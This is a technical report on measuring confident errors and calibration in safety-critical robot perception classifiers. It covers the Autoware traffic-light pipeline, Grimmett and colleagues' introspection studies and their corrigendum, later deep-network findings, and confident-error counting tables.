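# Evaluating confident errors and calibration in safety-critical robotic perception classifiers

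## What a perception classifier outputs and how a robot uses it

A perception classifier is a program that sorts sensor data, usually part of a camera image, into one of a fixed set of classes, such as red light or green light, pedestrian or background, or firm ground or mud. It also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the class is right. Robots and automated vehicles act on both the class and the confidence. A confident error is a wrong class with a high confidence. Anyone deciding whether a classifier is fit for a safety-critical job needs to know how often it is wrong, how often it makes confident errors, and how well calibrated it is. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at 0.8 should be right.

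This report counts several kinds of system as classifiers. Traffic-sign, traffic-light and pedestrian classifiers usually work on a crop, a small rectangle that another program has cut from the camera image. Terrain classifiers label the ground ahead as passable or not. An object detector works on the whole image, draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each box a class and a score. Researchers now also use vision-language models, large networks that take an image and a written question and answer in words. Such a model becomes a classifier when the robot's software asks it a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cup is on the table.

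### From a camera crop to stop or go

One example is the traffic-light classifier in Autoware, an open-source driving system. According to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_classifier*, the classifier receives an image cropped around a light and passes it through one of two neural networks, which take images of 128 by 128 or 224 by 224 pixels.

A classification network typically ends in one raw score per class, and a raw score can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the scores for one crop are 4 for green, 2 for red and 0 for yellow (invented numbers). The usual way to turn them into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

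pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This gives 0.867 for green, 0.117 for red and 0.016 for yellow. With only two classes, a single score s is enough, and the sigmoid function p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts it to a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Some older classifiers, such as support vector machines, output only a signed distance from the boundary between two classes. Engineers convert that distance to a probability using a sigmoid with two adjustable constants, which they fit on data kept out of training.

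Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. If every score in the example doubles, to 8, 4 and 0, the label is still green but its probability rises from 0.87 to 0.98. Two networks can therefore agree on every label and differ widely in confidence. Determining which network's probabilities are accurate, if either's are, requires comparing them with labelled data.

The software then chooses a label, normally the class with the highest probability, or applies a threshold if there are only two classes, for instance "pedestrian" at 0.5 or above. Autoware's classifier can also set a traffic light's colour to UNKNOWN and the confidence to 0.0 if the crop is empty or the sun is behind the light. The software passes on the label and the confidence together. ROS Index's *autoware_perception_msgs*, which catalogues the message formats that Autoware's programs exchange, lists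 a confidence field from 0.0 to 1.0 for traffic lights and a probability field with the same range for other objects.

The confidence starts to matter when the car has more than one reading of the same light. Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_multi_camera_fusion* describes software that converts each confidence p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), adds the result to a running total for that colour, and picks the colour with the highest total. A reading at 0.70 adds 0.85 and a reading at 0.95 adds 2.94. One wrong "green" at 0.95 therefore beats two correct "red" readings at 0.70, by 2.94 to 1.69, whereas a majority vote would have chosen red. At 0.99 the wrong reading adds 4.60, which is enough to beat five correct ones at 0.70. This method is sensible if the confidences are calibrated probabilities and the readings are independent, but if the confidences are inflated, it gives wrong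 readings too much weight.

The planner, the software that decides how the car moves, turns the colour into an action. Under the rule in Autoware Foundation's *Traffic Light*, it takes the most reliable recognition result and sets a stopping point unless that result is green or a matching arrow. The module's listed parameters cover margins, timeouts and speeds but include no minimum confidence for green, so a green at 0.55 confidence has the same effect on the car at this stage as one at 0.99. According to Autoware Foundation's *Behavior Velocity Planner*, the car also stops if the label is UNKNOWN or the result has timed out.

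Other designs use the probability itself to choose an action. The simplest version has two states, an object in the path or a clear path, and two actions, stop or go. The robot chooses the action with the lower expected loss. If both mistakes are equally bad, it stops whenever the probability of an object is above 0.5. If a collision is worse than an unnecessary stop, the threshold is lower by an amount that depends on the losses assigned to the two mistakes.

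### Precision, recall and F1

An evaluator scores a classifier by running it on test data with known answers and comparing each predicted label with the correct one. For a pedestrian classifier, where "pedestrian" is the positive class, each comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Label: pedestrian | Label: background |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed pedestrian |
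| No pedestrian | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Filled in with counts, this table is the confusion matrix. A classifier with more classes has a larger one, with a row and a column for each class. The standard measures all come from the four counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all labels that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "pedestrian" labels that are right.
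- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is low if either of them is low.

None of these formulas includes a probability. The evaluator applies the threshold before counting, so the counts don't show how far each score was from the threshold. Suppose a crop shows an empty pavement and the threshold is 0.5. The crop adds one false positive whether the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so precision, recall and F1 are the same in both cases. They differ only if the threshold changes. Raising it to 0.6, for example, removes the error at 0.51 but not the one at 0.99.

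Published figures for working systems often include only accuracy. The Autoware Foundation reports that the better of its two networks for vehicle signals reached 99.81% accuracy on 10,000 test images of Japanese traffic lights, which means 19 wrong labels. The documentation gives no other measure of performance, so a reader can't tell whether the network's confidence in those 19 labels was near 0.5 or near 1. An integrator therefore couldn't tell whether a rule such as "treat any green below 0.9 as unknown" would catch all of the errors or none.

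### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Confidence, in the sense that applies from here on, is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. In the traffic-light example it is 0.867. Some evaluators prefer a measure of doubt that takes in all the classes, and the common choice is normalised entropy, which Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, for example, used in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* to compare classifiers for driving tasks. For c classes it is

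H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ) / log(c)

Dividing by log(c) keeps the entropy between 0, when one class has all the probability, and 1, when every class has an equal share. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.08, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97. The scale is very uneven, so a classifier that favours one class by only 60 to 40 is already close to the maximum.

With two classes, confidence and entropy carry the same information, because one falls exactly as the other rises. With three or more, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the entropies are 0.61 and 0.86. Which measure is more useful depends on the robot. If it only has to decide whether to accept the top label, confidence is simpler and easier to check against observed frequencies.

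That check measures calibration, which is a property of groups of predictions, since a single prediction at 0.8 is either right or wrong. An evaluator gathers many predictions made at about 0.8 and counts how many were correct. The classifier is overconfident at that level if only 60% were correct, and underconfident if 95% were.

Calibration, accuracy and ranking are different properties, though people often confuse them. Ranking is the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions and 80 are right, so its accuracy is 80% whatever its confidences are. If all 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.8, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on this data, but its confidence is useless for picking out the 20 mistakes. If the 80 right answers instead have a confidence of 0.99 and the 20 wrong ones 0.95, the ranking is perfect, and a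 threshold of 0.97 would reject every mistake and keep every right answer. Calibration is poor in this second case, because the average confidence is 0.98 while accuracy is 80%, and a robot that accepts any prediction above 0.9 would act on all 20 mistakes.

The area under the ROC curve is also widely used, and it needs no threshold. It measures how reliably positive examples score above negative ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Squeezing every probability into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 would leave it unchanged as long as the order stayed the same. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a catalogue of ways evaluators misuse such scores, warns that measures of discrimination do not assess whether class scores reflect the classifier's confidence. Assessing that requires calibration measures, which have pitfalls of their own.

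### What a robot can do about low confidence

A classifier's confidence matters more in a robot than in a program that sorts holiday photographs, because the robot can do something other than accept the label. When confidence is low, it can slow down, move to see better, or ask somebody.

Several recent designs include these options. In the framework proposed in *When to Make a Decision* (2026) for mobile robots with arms, low detector confidence can trigger a further inspection of the object, and the robot starts its task only once confidence passes a set threshold. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the software gives a vision-language model the same yes-or-no question in several wordings. If the answers disagree, the robot moves in a direction output by the model, takes a new picture and tries again, up to a fixed number of viewpoints. This catches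 inconsistent answers but misses a wrong answer that is the same for every wording. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the planner can ask a person when it is unclear which way is passable. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) lists handing control to a less capable but safer system and switching to a fail-safe mode as further fallbacks when a monitor detects a problem.

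These fallbacks can cause delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco during which the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. So many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo has since begun making the cars more decisive at dark signals.

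A human answer can also be wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Neither document gives any classifier's confidence, so they show what happens after a car requests help but not what prompted the request.

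Low confidence does not always make a robot more cautious. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025) describes a trial on a real robot in which the detector's confidence for one object, the mustard, fell below a threshold of 0.5 because of the camera's angle and distance. The software discarded the detection, so the robot planned as if the mustard were not there. Designers choose how a system handles low-confidence detections, and an evaluator needs to know what they chose before deciding which errors are harmless.

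Confidence also does not measure danger. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) recorded 973 detections and found that people had the highest average confidence, 0.870, and were the closest objects, at 0.91 metres on average. Cabinets were about as close but had an average confidence of 0.613. A rule that widened the safety margin as confidence fell would have left the smallest margin around the people. Confidence accounted for 9.1% of the variation in the study's risk score, and obstacle geometry accounted for 36.8%.

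All the fallbacks need some sign of doubt to trigger them. A confident error gives no such sign, so the wrong label goes to the planner and the robot acts on it. As Rahman and colleagues point out, deep networks often make mistakes with high confidence on data unlike their training data, and robots in the open world meet such data frequently. One partial defence is to keep checking after the first answer. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) includes a trigger for what it calls "hallucinated certainty". If a vision-language model's confidence starts high but drops as the robot gets closer, the robot makes a new plan. The trigger can only help if the confidence drops before the robot has acted.

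## How classifiers with equal F1 can differ in their wrong predictions

Classifiers A and B are invented examples used from here on. Both label crops as "pedestrian" or "background" with a threshold of 0.5. An evaluator runs them on the same 1,000 test crops, of which 200 show a pedestrian and 800 show only background.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 180 |
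| False negatives (missed pedestrians) | 20 | 20 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 20 | 20 |
| True negatives | 780 | 780 |
| Precision, recall and F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence of the 960 right predictions | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Confidence of the 40 wrong predictions | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Classifiers A and B have identical confusion matrices, so every measure computed from them, including F1, is the same. They differ in the probabilities they assign when they miss a pedestrian. A gives "background" 0.60 and "pedestrian" 0.40, while B gives "pedestrian" only 0.01.

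Suppose the robot acts on any label with a confidence of at least 0.9 and otherwise slows down and takes another picture. With A, it acts on the 960 correct labels and takes another picture for all 40 wrong ones. With B, it acts on every label, including the 20 that miss a pedestrian. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would make B worse, because the robot would reject all of B's correct labels and act only on the 40 wrong ones.

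Lowering the threshold for "pedestrian" also helps only A. At 0.3 instead of 0.5, A finds all 200 pedestrians and still raises only 20 false alarms, because its correctly labelled background crops have a pedestrian probability of 0.06. B gives its missed pedestrians a probability of 0.01, which is lower than it gives its correctly labelled background crops, so a threshold low enough to find them would label all 1,000 crops as pedestrians. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, would therefore distinguish A from B even though F1 at 0.5 does not.

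In real classifiers, right and wrong predictions overlap in confidence. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues at Oxford measured how much classifiers differ in practice. Their 2013 conference paper, *Knowing When We Don't Know*, compared five classifiers and argued that good precision and recall are not enough for a robot that can ask a person or gather more data when it is unsure. A longer study by Grimmett and colleagues, published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2016, compared seven, but a later corrigendum withdrew part of its conclusion. The group calls a classifier "introspective" if it is uncertain when it is wrong and confident when it is right, so A is introspective and B is the reverse.

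The seven classifiers all predate the spread of deep networks in robotics:

- Two support vector machines (SVMs), one linear and one non-linear. Each finds a single boundary that keeps as far as possible from the nearest training examples of both classes.
- LogitBoost, which trains 500 simple classifiers in sequence, with weights on the training examples that depend on how the earlier ones performed. It combines their outputs into one score.
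- A random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which learns from a different sample of the images and their features. The probability of a class is the share of trees that vote for it.
- Two Gaussian process classifiers, again linear and non-linear, which average over all the boundaries that fit the training data and give more weight to the likelier ones.
- The informative vector machine, a faster approximation to a Gaussian process classifier. In these tests it used 40% of the training examples.

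### Signs that the classifiers had never seen

In the first test of the 2016 study, Grimmett and colleagues trained the classifiers to tell German stop signs from lorries-prohibited signs, using 200 images of each. The classifiers received each image as a list of 200 numbers, each measuring how well a small patch from a stored dictionary matched part of the sign. On another 200 images of each sign, all seven classifiers scored 1.000 for precision, recall and F1.

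A perfect score leaves no errors to compare, so the researchers then presented five signs that were absent from training: roadworks ahead, keep left, 70 km/h, yield and right ahead. The classifiers could answer only "stop" or "lorries prohibited", so every answer was wrong and the best possible output was close to 0.5. The researchers repeated the procedure 40 times, each time with a new dictionary and newly drawn training and test images. They calculated each classifier's mean normalised entropy on each sign, where 0 is certainty and 1 is complete doubt.

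| Classifier | Mean entropy on its most confident sign | Mean entropy on its least confident sign |
|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Linear SVM | 0.177 | 0.705 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.407 | 0.641 |
| Random forest | 0.394 | 0.904 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.539 | 0.931 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.569 | 0.925 |

LogitBoost made predictions with near-total confidence on types of sign that were not in its training data. Its highest entropy was 0.059, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.993 in a two-class prediction. The non-linear Gaussian process did far better, although its entropies look more reassuring than the equivalent confidences. An entropy of 0.934 corresponds to a confidence of 0.65, but 0.546 corresponds to 0.87, which is high for an answer that can't be right. The classifiers were generally most confident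 about the 70 km/h sign, which the researchers attributed to its similarity to the lorries-prohibited sign.

The ranking was less clear in the 2013 version of the test, in which Grimmett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times. F1 on the two known signs ranged from 0.982 to 0.997. LogitBoost was again almost certain about every unseen sign, with mean entropies from 0.007 to 0.021. Mean entropies for the non-linear Gaussian process ranged from 0.259 to 0.804, and the linear Gaussian process was more confident than the non-linear SVM on three of the five signs. The advantage of Gaussian processes over SVMs therefore depended on the set-up.

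### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

Testing on the unseen signs guarantees errors, but it is artificial. To study ordinary errors, Grimmett and colleagues trained the same seven classifiers to separate an object from background on three public datasets: traffic lights in Paris, Daimler's pedestrian images, and cars from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car in a German city. They call this detection, although the classifiers label ready-made crops and don't search a whole image.

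The training sets were kept small, at 200 or 250 objects and 500 background crops, partly so that rare and serious errors would occur often enough to study. The test sets were much larger: 1,000 traffic lights with 2,500 background crops, 8,000 pedestrians with 16,000, and 2,000 cars with 5,000. The F1 values at a threshold of 0.5 were as follows.

| Classifier | Traffic lights | Daimler pedestrians | KITTI cars |
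|---|---|---|---|
| Informative vector machine | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.790 |
| Linear SVM | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.757 |
| LogitBoost | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.744 | 0.682 |

The classifiers perform similarly on traffic lights. On KITTI, the informative vector machine, the non-linear Gaussian process and the non-linear SVM have the same F1 to three decimal places, so they are a real counterpart to A and B. The random forest isn't comparable on the two harder datasets. On pedestrians, its precision was 0.984 but its recall was 0.598, so it missed about four in ten.

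The researchers then plotted how many right and wrong predictions each classifier had made below each level of entropy. The SVMs and LogitBoost were generally more confident than the Gaussian processes, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The Gaussian processes made most of their mistakes at high entropy, but they also made fewer confident correct predictions, so a robot using one would ask for help more often. The forest's probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, whether it was right or wrong.

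Another of their plots shows what share of the errors falls within a window around a probability of 0.5 as the window widens equally on both sides. A's errors have pedestrian probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so its curve would jump from 0 to 100% when the window reaches 0.10 on each side. B's errors are at 0.01 and 0.99, so its curve would stay at 0 until the window reaches 0.49 on each side.

For the real classifiers, the researchers sampled 1,000 object crops and 1,000 background crops from each dataset. The window curves for the Gaussian processes, the informative vector machine and the random forest rose earlier than those for the SVMs and LogitBoost on all three datasets. The forest's curve came closest to the ideal, which shows a weakness of this plot. A classifier that gave every crop either 0.49 or 0.51 would have an almost perfect curve, yet the robot would have no reason to trust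 any of its labels. The curve is therefore only useful alongside a measure of confidence in the correct predictions.

### The argument for averaging over models

Grimmett and colleagues explain the pattern by how each classifier uses its training data. Many different boundaries can separate the same set of training images. An SVM or LogitBoost settles on one of them, and its probability for a new image depends on that boundary alone. A Gaussian process classifier takes all the boundaries m in its family, weights each by how probable it is given the training data D, and averages their predictions for the image x:

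p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | m, x) p(m | D) dm

The plausible boundaries mostly agree near the training images, so averaging changes little there, but they diverge further away. Suppose four equally plausible boundaries give probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.06 that an unfamiliar crop shows a pedestrian (invented numbers). A classifier that has settled on the first boundary would report 0.99, as B would, while A would report the average, 0.60. A random forest similarly averages its 500 trees, but it always gives them equal weight.

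The argument holds only if unfamiliar objects lie far from the training data, which the researchers concede they can't guarantee. Non-linear SVMs and Gaussian processes measure distance after transforming the image features with a function called a kernel, which may place a new kind of object close to a familiar one. The informative vector machine also often did better than the full Gaussian process, even though it only approximates it. The researchers attribute this to better optimisation in the software library they used for it, so some of the differences between classifiers may come from software rather than averaging.

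Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 study, which Grimmett and colleagues discuss, had already offered a rival explanation. It linked poor probabilities to the way SVMs and boosting maximise the gap between classes, and found that SVMs gave good probabilities after a further calibration step. If that explanation is right, an engineer can keep the SVM and correct its output. But if the averaging argument is right, a correction that uses only the SVM's score can't restore the disagreement between boundaries, because the SVM never recorded it.

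### The cost sweep and the corrigendum

In the 2016 study, Grimmett and colleagues also tested whether these differences in confidence lead to better decisions. A simulated robot chose to stop or go, whichever had the lower expected penalty. Right decisions had no penalty, and an unnecessary stop had a penalty of 1. The researchers raised the penalty for driving on when an object was present in steps from 1 to 10 million, and recorded the number of right decisions and the total penalty at each step.

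The upper end of this range depends on extreme probabilities. When a missed object is penalized 10 million times as heavily as a false alarm, the robot drives on only if the probability of an object is below about one in 10 million. A single miss then outweighs all possible false alarms in the test set combined, so the total penalty can depend on a few crops.

In the original article, the SVMs accumulated steeply rising penalties for confident misses. The researchers concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents, even with a lower F1. They illustrated this conclusion with a chart of catastrophic decisions on the first page.

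The researchers later found a fault in how they had converted the SVMs' scores to probabilities. Because of the limits they had set for the fitting procedure, the SVMs never returned a probability between roughly one in a million and 0.0025, and some outputs that belonged in that gap ended up below it. For example, if a miss is treated as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot stops when the probability of an object is above about 0.0001. It would stop for a crop correctly given a probability of 0.001, but it would drive on if the fault pushed that output below one in a million. The fault had therefore turned some cautious decisions into catastrophic ones, which inflated the SVMs' count of catastrophic decisions.

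In the corrigendum, which follows the article in the authors' copy, Grimmett and colleagues remove the gap, rerun the sweep ten times and replace the affected charts. The non-linear SVM improved the most. On traffic lights the linear SVM also improved, but its decisions still incurred a higher penalty than those of every other classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than before. On KITTI the linear SVM did as badly as before. In the additional runs, the linear Gaussian process, one of the classifiers that average over models, also made catastrophic decisions.

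No real classifier avoided catastrophic decisions on all three datasets while remaining useful. The random forest avoided high-cost errors only because all its predictions were uncertain. The researchers now conclude that Gaussian processes are "slightly more introspective" than SVMs, but that the differences are too small to affect decisions consistently. They say the probability conversion and the choice of kernel, which they had not controlled, may have influenced the results.

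The correction is easy to miss because the abstract of Grimmett and colleagues' article in the Technical University of Munich's publication catalogue still states that better introspection leads to improved decision making. The fault affected only the most extreme probabilities, so the results on unseen signs still hold. The general shape of the error-window curves, which the researchers redrew from ten runs, also holds.

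The corrigendum also introduces two idealised classifiers, "uniform" and "optimal", to isolate the effect of confident errors. Both are wrong 25% of the time. The uniform classifier has the same chance of error at every output, so it is wrong as often at 0.99 as at 0.51. The optimal classifier makes all its mistakes around 0.5 and is always right once its entropy falls below a certain level. The SVMs and LogitBoost were overconfident on the error-window curve, even compared with the uniform classifier.

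For each idealised classifier, the researchers ran ten simulations of 2,000 objects and 5,000 background crops and applied the same cost sweep. The optimal classifier's total cost was no higher than the uniform classifier's at every cost ratio (the cost of a missed object divided by the cost of a false alarm). The uniform classifier made catastrophic mistakes, much as the real classifiers did. As the cost ratio rises, a robot using the optimal classifier eventually stops for everything, at a total cost of at most 5,000, or 1 for each background crop.

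The researchers simulated these two classifiers and chose where their errors fall. The simulations therefore show that the confidence of errors can change the outcome when the error rate is the same. They don't show that a robot would get that benefit by switching from an SVM to a Gaussian process, and neither does the corrected evidence from real classifiers.

### What later work found for deep networks

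Grimmett and colleagues left deep networks to future work. The closest later parallel is *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, in which Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) trained a deep network to sort crops into pedestrians, cars and cyclists on the KITTI and Lyft Level 5 driving datasets. They then replaced only the trained network's softmax step. The replacement looks up how common each raw score was for each class in the training data, combines that with a bell curve fitted to the same scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

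On Lyft's camera images, the F-score was 92.85% with softmax and 92.91% with the substitute, but the mean score of false positives fell from 0.939 to 0.383. On objects outside the three classes, such as buses and trees, the mean score fell from 0.996 to 0.375. The lowest possible top score with three classes is 0.333, so networks with nearly equal F-scores can give their wrong predictions scores close to either the maximum or the minimum.

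It is less clear whether the substitute is safer. It also lowers the scores of correct predictions, and the results table does not give their mean score, so the new outputs may resemble the random forest's low confidence across all predictions. Melotti and colleagues also chose the substitute's settings by trial, looking for values that preserved the F-score. In a further test with another network, a larger smoothing constant moved the scores further from 0 and 1. A designer can therefore lower the confidence of errors just by changing a setting that affects every prediction.

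A classifier with high overall accuracy can still make errors with high confidence. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 pretrained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold could raise its accuracy on the accepted images above 95%, so at least one in 20 of even its most confident predictions was wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM's accuracy stayed above 95% whenever coverage, the share of images on which the system accepts the answer, was below 50%.

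Moving to a bigger network of the same type doesn't reliably help. In one family of networks that Galil and colleagues examined, larger and more accurate versions were better at giving errors lower confidence than correct answers, but worse calibrated. In another family, the opposite was true.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) offers a similar example from ImageNet, comparing AlexNet, an early deep network with 57% accuracy, to ConvNeXt-base, a modern one with 84%. On a measure of how well confidence separates errors from correct answers, where lower is better, ConvNeXt-base scored 0.301, worse than AlexNet's 0.223. When the researchers used a different method to calculate confidence from the same raw scores, ConvNeXt-base improved to 0.162. The network's outputs therefore already contained the information needed to spot many of its errors, but softmax confidence extracted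 it poorly.

Overconfidence is still common. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images but an accuracy of 92.4%. In an example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a standard network read a handwritten 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence. The thesis's proposed network, which predicts sets of classes, read the digit correctly but with only 49.7% confidence. A robot with a 90% confidence threshold would have accepted the wrong answer and rejected the correct one, though a single image is weak evidence for either design.

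The deep-learning counterpart of a Gaussian process's averaging is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that ensembles were among the few methods that clearly improved the separation of right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gain was tiny in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), where the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors rose from 0.851 for a single classifier to 0.854 for an ensemble of five. Averaging can lower the confidence of an error only if the models disagree about it, and that ensemble combined five "heads", or final layers, which probably disagree less than five complete networks would.

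The evidence linking distance to error is weaker. In *ShiftGuard*, misclassified images lay further from the centre of their predicted class than correctly classified ones (mean standardised distance 0.714 versus 0.558). But distance was worse than confidence alone at identifying errors, and adding it to a combination of confidence and entropy reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.924 to 0.881. These results come from one run on familiar classes, whereas Grimmett and colleagues focused mainly on unfamiliar objects, where distance may be more useful.

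Errors at the top of the confidence range remain hard to catch with any of these methods. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports about 600 predictions per run with a confidence of 0.90 or more, of which about 15 were wrong. Among these predictions, checking whether the label stayed the same after a slight change to the image was no better than chance at finding the errors, with an area under the curve of 0.508. The margin between the leading classes did better, at 0.773, but a randomly chosen error would still have a larger margin than a randomly chosen correct prediction almost a quarter of the time.

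## Counting confident errors

Before counting confident errors, an evaluator has to choose a confidence score and a threshold above which a prediction counts as confident. Both choices affect the count, so the evaluator should make them before looking at any test results.

### Choosing the score and the cut

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, and entropy usually gives much the same result. In *ShiftGuard*, which used a ten-class classifier, the two scores ranked the test images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) lists two other options, the largest raw score and the "energy", which combines all the raw scores. Softmax discards some of the information in raw scores. For example, adding 5 to all of them raises the largest by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

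Engineers can also train a separate model to predict when the perception system will fail. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) did this in *Introspective Perception* for a small drone that flew through a forest using one forward-facing camera. The drone's software estimated depth from the video and judged which of 78 possible paths were clear. To get training data, the researchers also recorded the scene with a stereo camera, treated its depth map as correct, and calculated the share of paths the single-camera system had judged correctly. They trained a neural network on still frames and on the motion between frames, then fed its features into a support vector machine that outputs a failure score from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the drone stops following its plan and shifts position without turning for three seconds, so its next images are easier to interpret.

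This kind of predictor needs only the camera images, so it can be added to a vision system that outputs no confidence. But it doesn't use the system's answer, so it would give the same score to a right label and a wrong label for the same image. It is also trained on one system's mistakes, so engineers would need to retrain it after replacing that system. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes later predictors that estimate the probability of an error in each region of an image, and applies one to a stereo depth estimator.

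*Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses a record of a pedestrian detector's past performance at each place on a route to predict where it will fail. A place with no history starts with an estimated success rate of 0.5, and after 18 correct detections out of 20 the estimate is (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 0.86. The car offers to drive itself where the record is good and asks a human to drive where it is poor. Over 60 km of city driving data, this led to fewer wrong decisions about when to offer autonomy. The car can also check the record before it sets off, which is useful because a driver can need 15 seconds to take back control and 40 seconds to stabilise the car, according to research the paper cites. The method assumes that the detector will perform similarly whenever the car returns to a place in similar conditions.

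After choosing the score, the evaluator sets the cut using validation data, a labelled set kept separate from the training and test data. Suppose a classifier's most confident error on the test set has a confidence of 0.93. An evaluator who had seen the test results could set the cut at 0.94 and report no confident errors, but that result would be a poor estimate of how often the classifier makes confident errors on new images.

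A confidence threshold that suits one classifier may not suit another. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's defence laboratory on safety arguments, compare two ways of measuring a network's confidence. Both separated right from wrong predictions well, but one generally gave lower values and did so at a threshold of about 0.7, compared with about 0.9 for the other. They conclude that a safety requirement should limit the resulting error rate rather than specify a threshold, and that developers must find a new threshold every time they retrain the network.

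### The four-way table

The evaluator then runs the classifier on the test data and sorts its predictions by whether they are right and whether they reach the cut. With a cut of 0.9, the results for A and B are:

| | A: confident | A: not confident | B: confident | B: not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 960 | 0 | 960 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) use the same table for networks that assign a class to every pixel of a driving scene. They argue that confident errors matter most in robotics because such errors cause accidents, whereas low confidence in correct answers only makes a robot too cautious. They allow for exceptions where later software filters out mistakes, such as a mapping program that takes a majority vote over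 several views of the same place.

Williams and colleagues call a confident, correct prediction a true positive and a confident error of any kind a false positive. A confidently missed pedestrian is therefore a false positive in their table but a false negative in the ordinary confusion matrix. A report that gives "false positives" is ambiguous unless it says which table they come from.

The evaluator should also make a separate table for each true class and each direction of error. B's 40 confident errors are 4% of all crops, but they include 20 of the 200 pedestrians (10%) and 20 of the 800 background crops (2.5%). If all 40 had been missed pedestrians, the overall figure would still be 4%, but B would have confidently missed one pedestrian in five. A traffic-light classifier needs separate counts for red read as green and green read as red, because only the first error could send a car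 into crossing traffic.

Errors in real classifiers tend to cluster in a few classes. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, and made no other confusion between two classes more than 28 times. It recognised 97.1% of cars but only 83.7% of cats. Splitting the table this finely leaves many cells with small counts, and a zero in a small cell is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

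### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend two rates that come straight from the table. For N test inputs and a cut t:

- Remaining error rate = (wrong predictions with confidence of at least t) / N
- Remaining accuracy rate = (right predictions with confidence of at least t) / N

The first is the confident-error rate. The remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate measure the errors and correct predictions left after the robot rejects every prediction below the cut and switches to a safe fallback. At a cut of 0.9, A has a remaining error rate of 0 and a remaining accuracy rate of 0.96, while B has 0.04 and 0.96.

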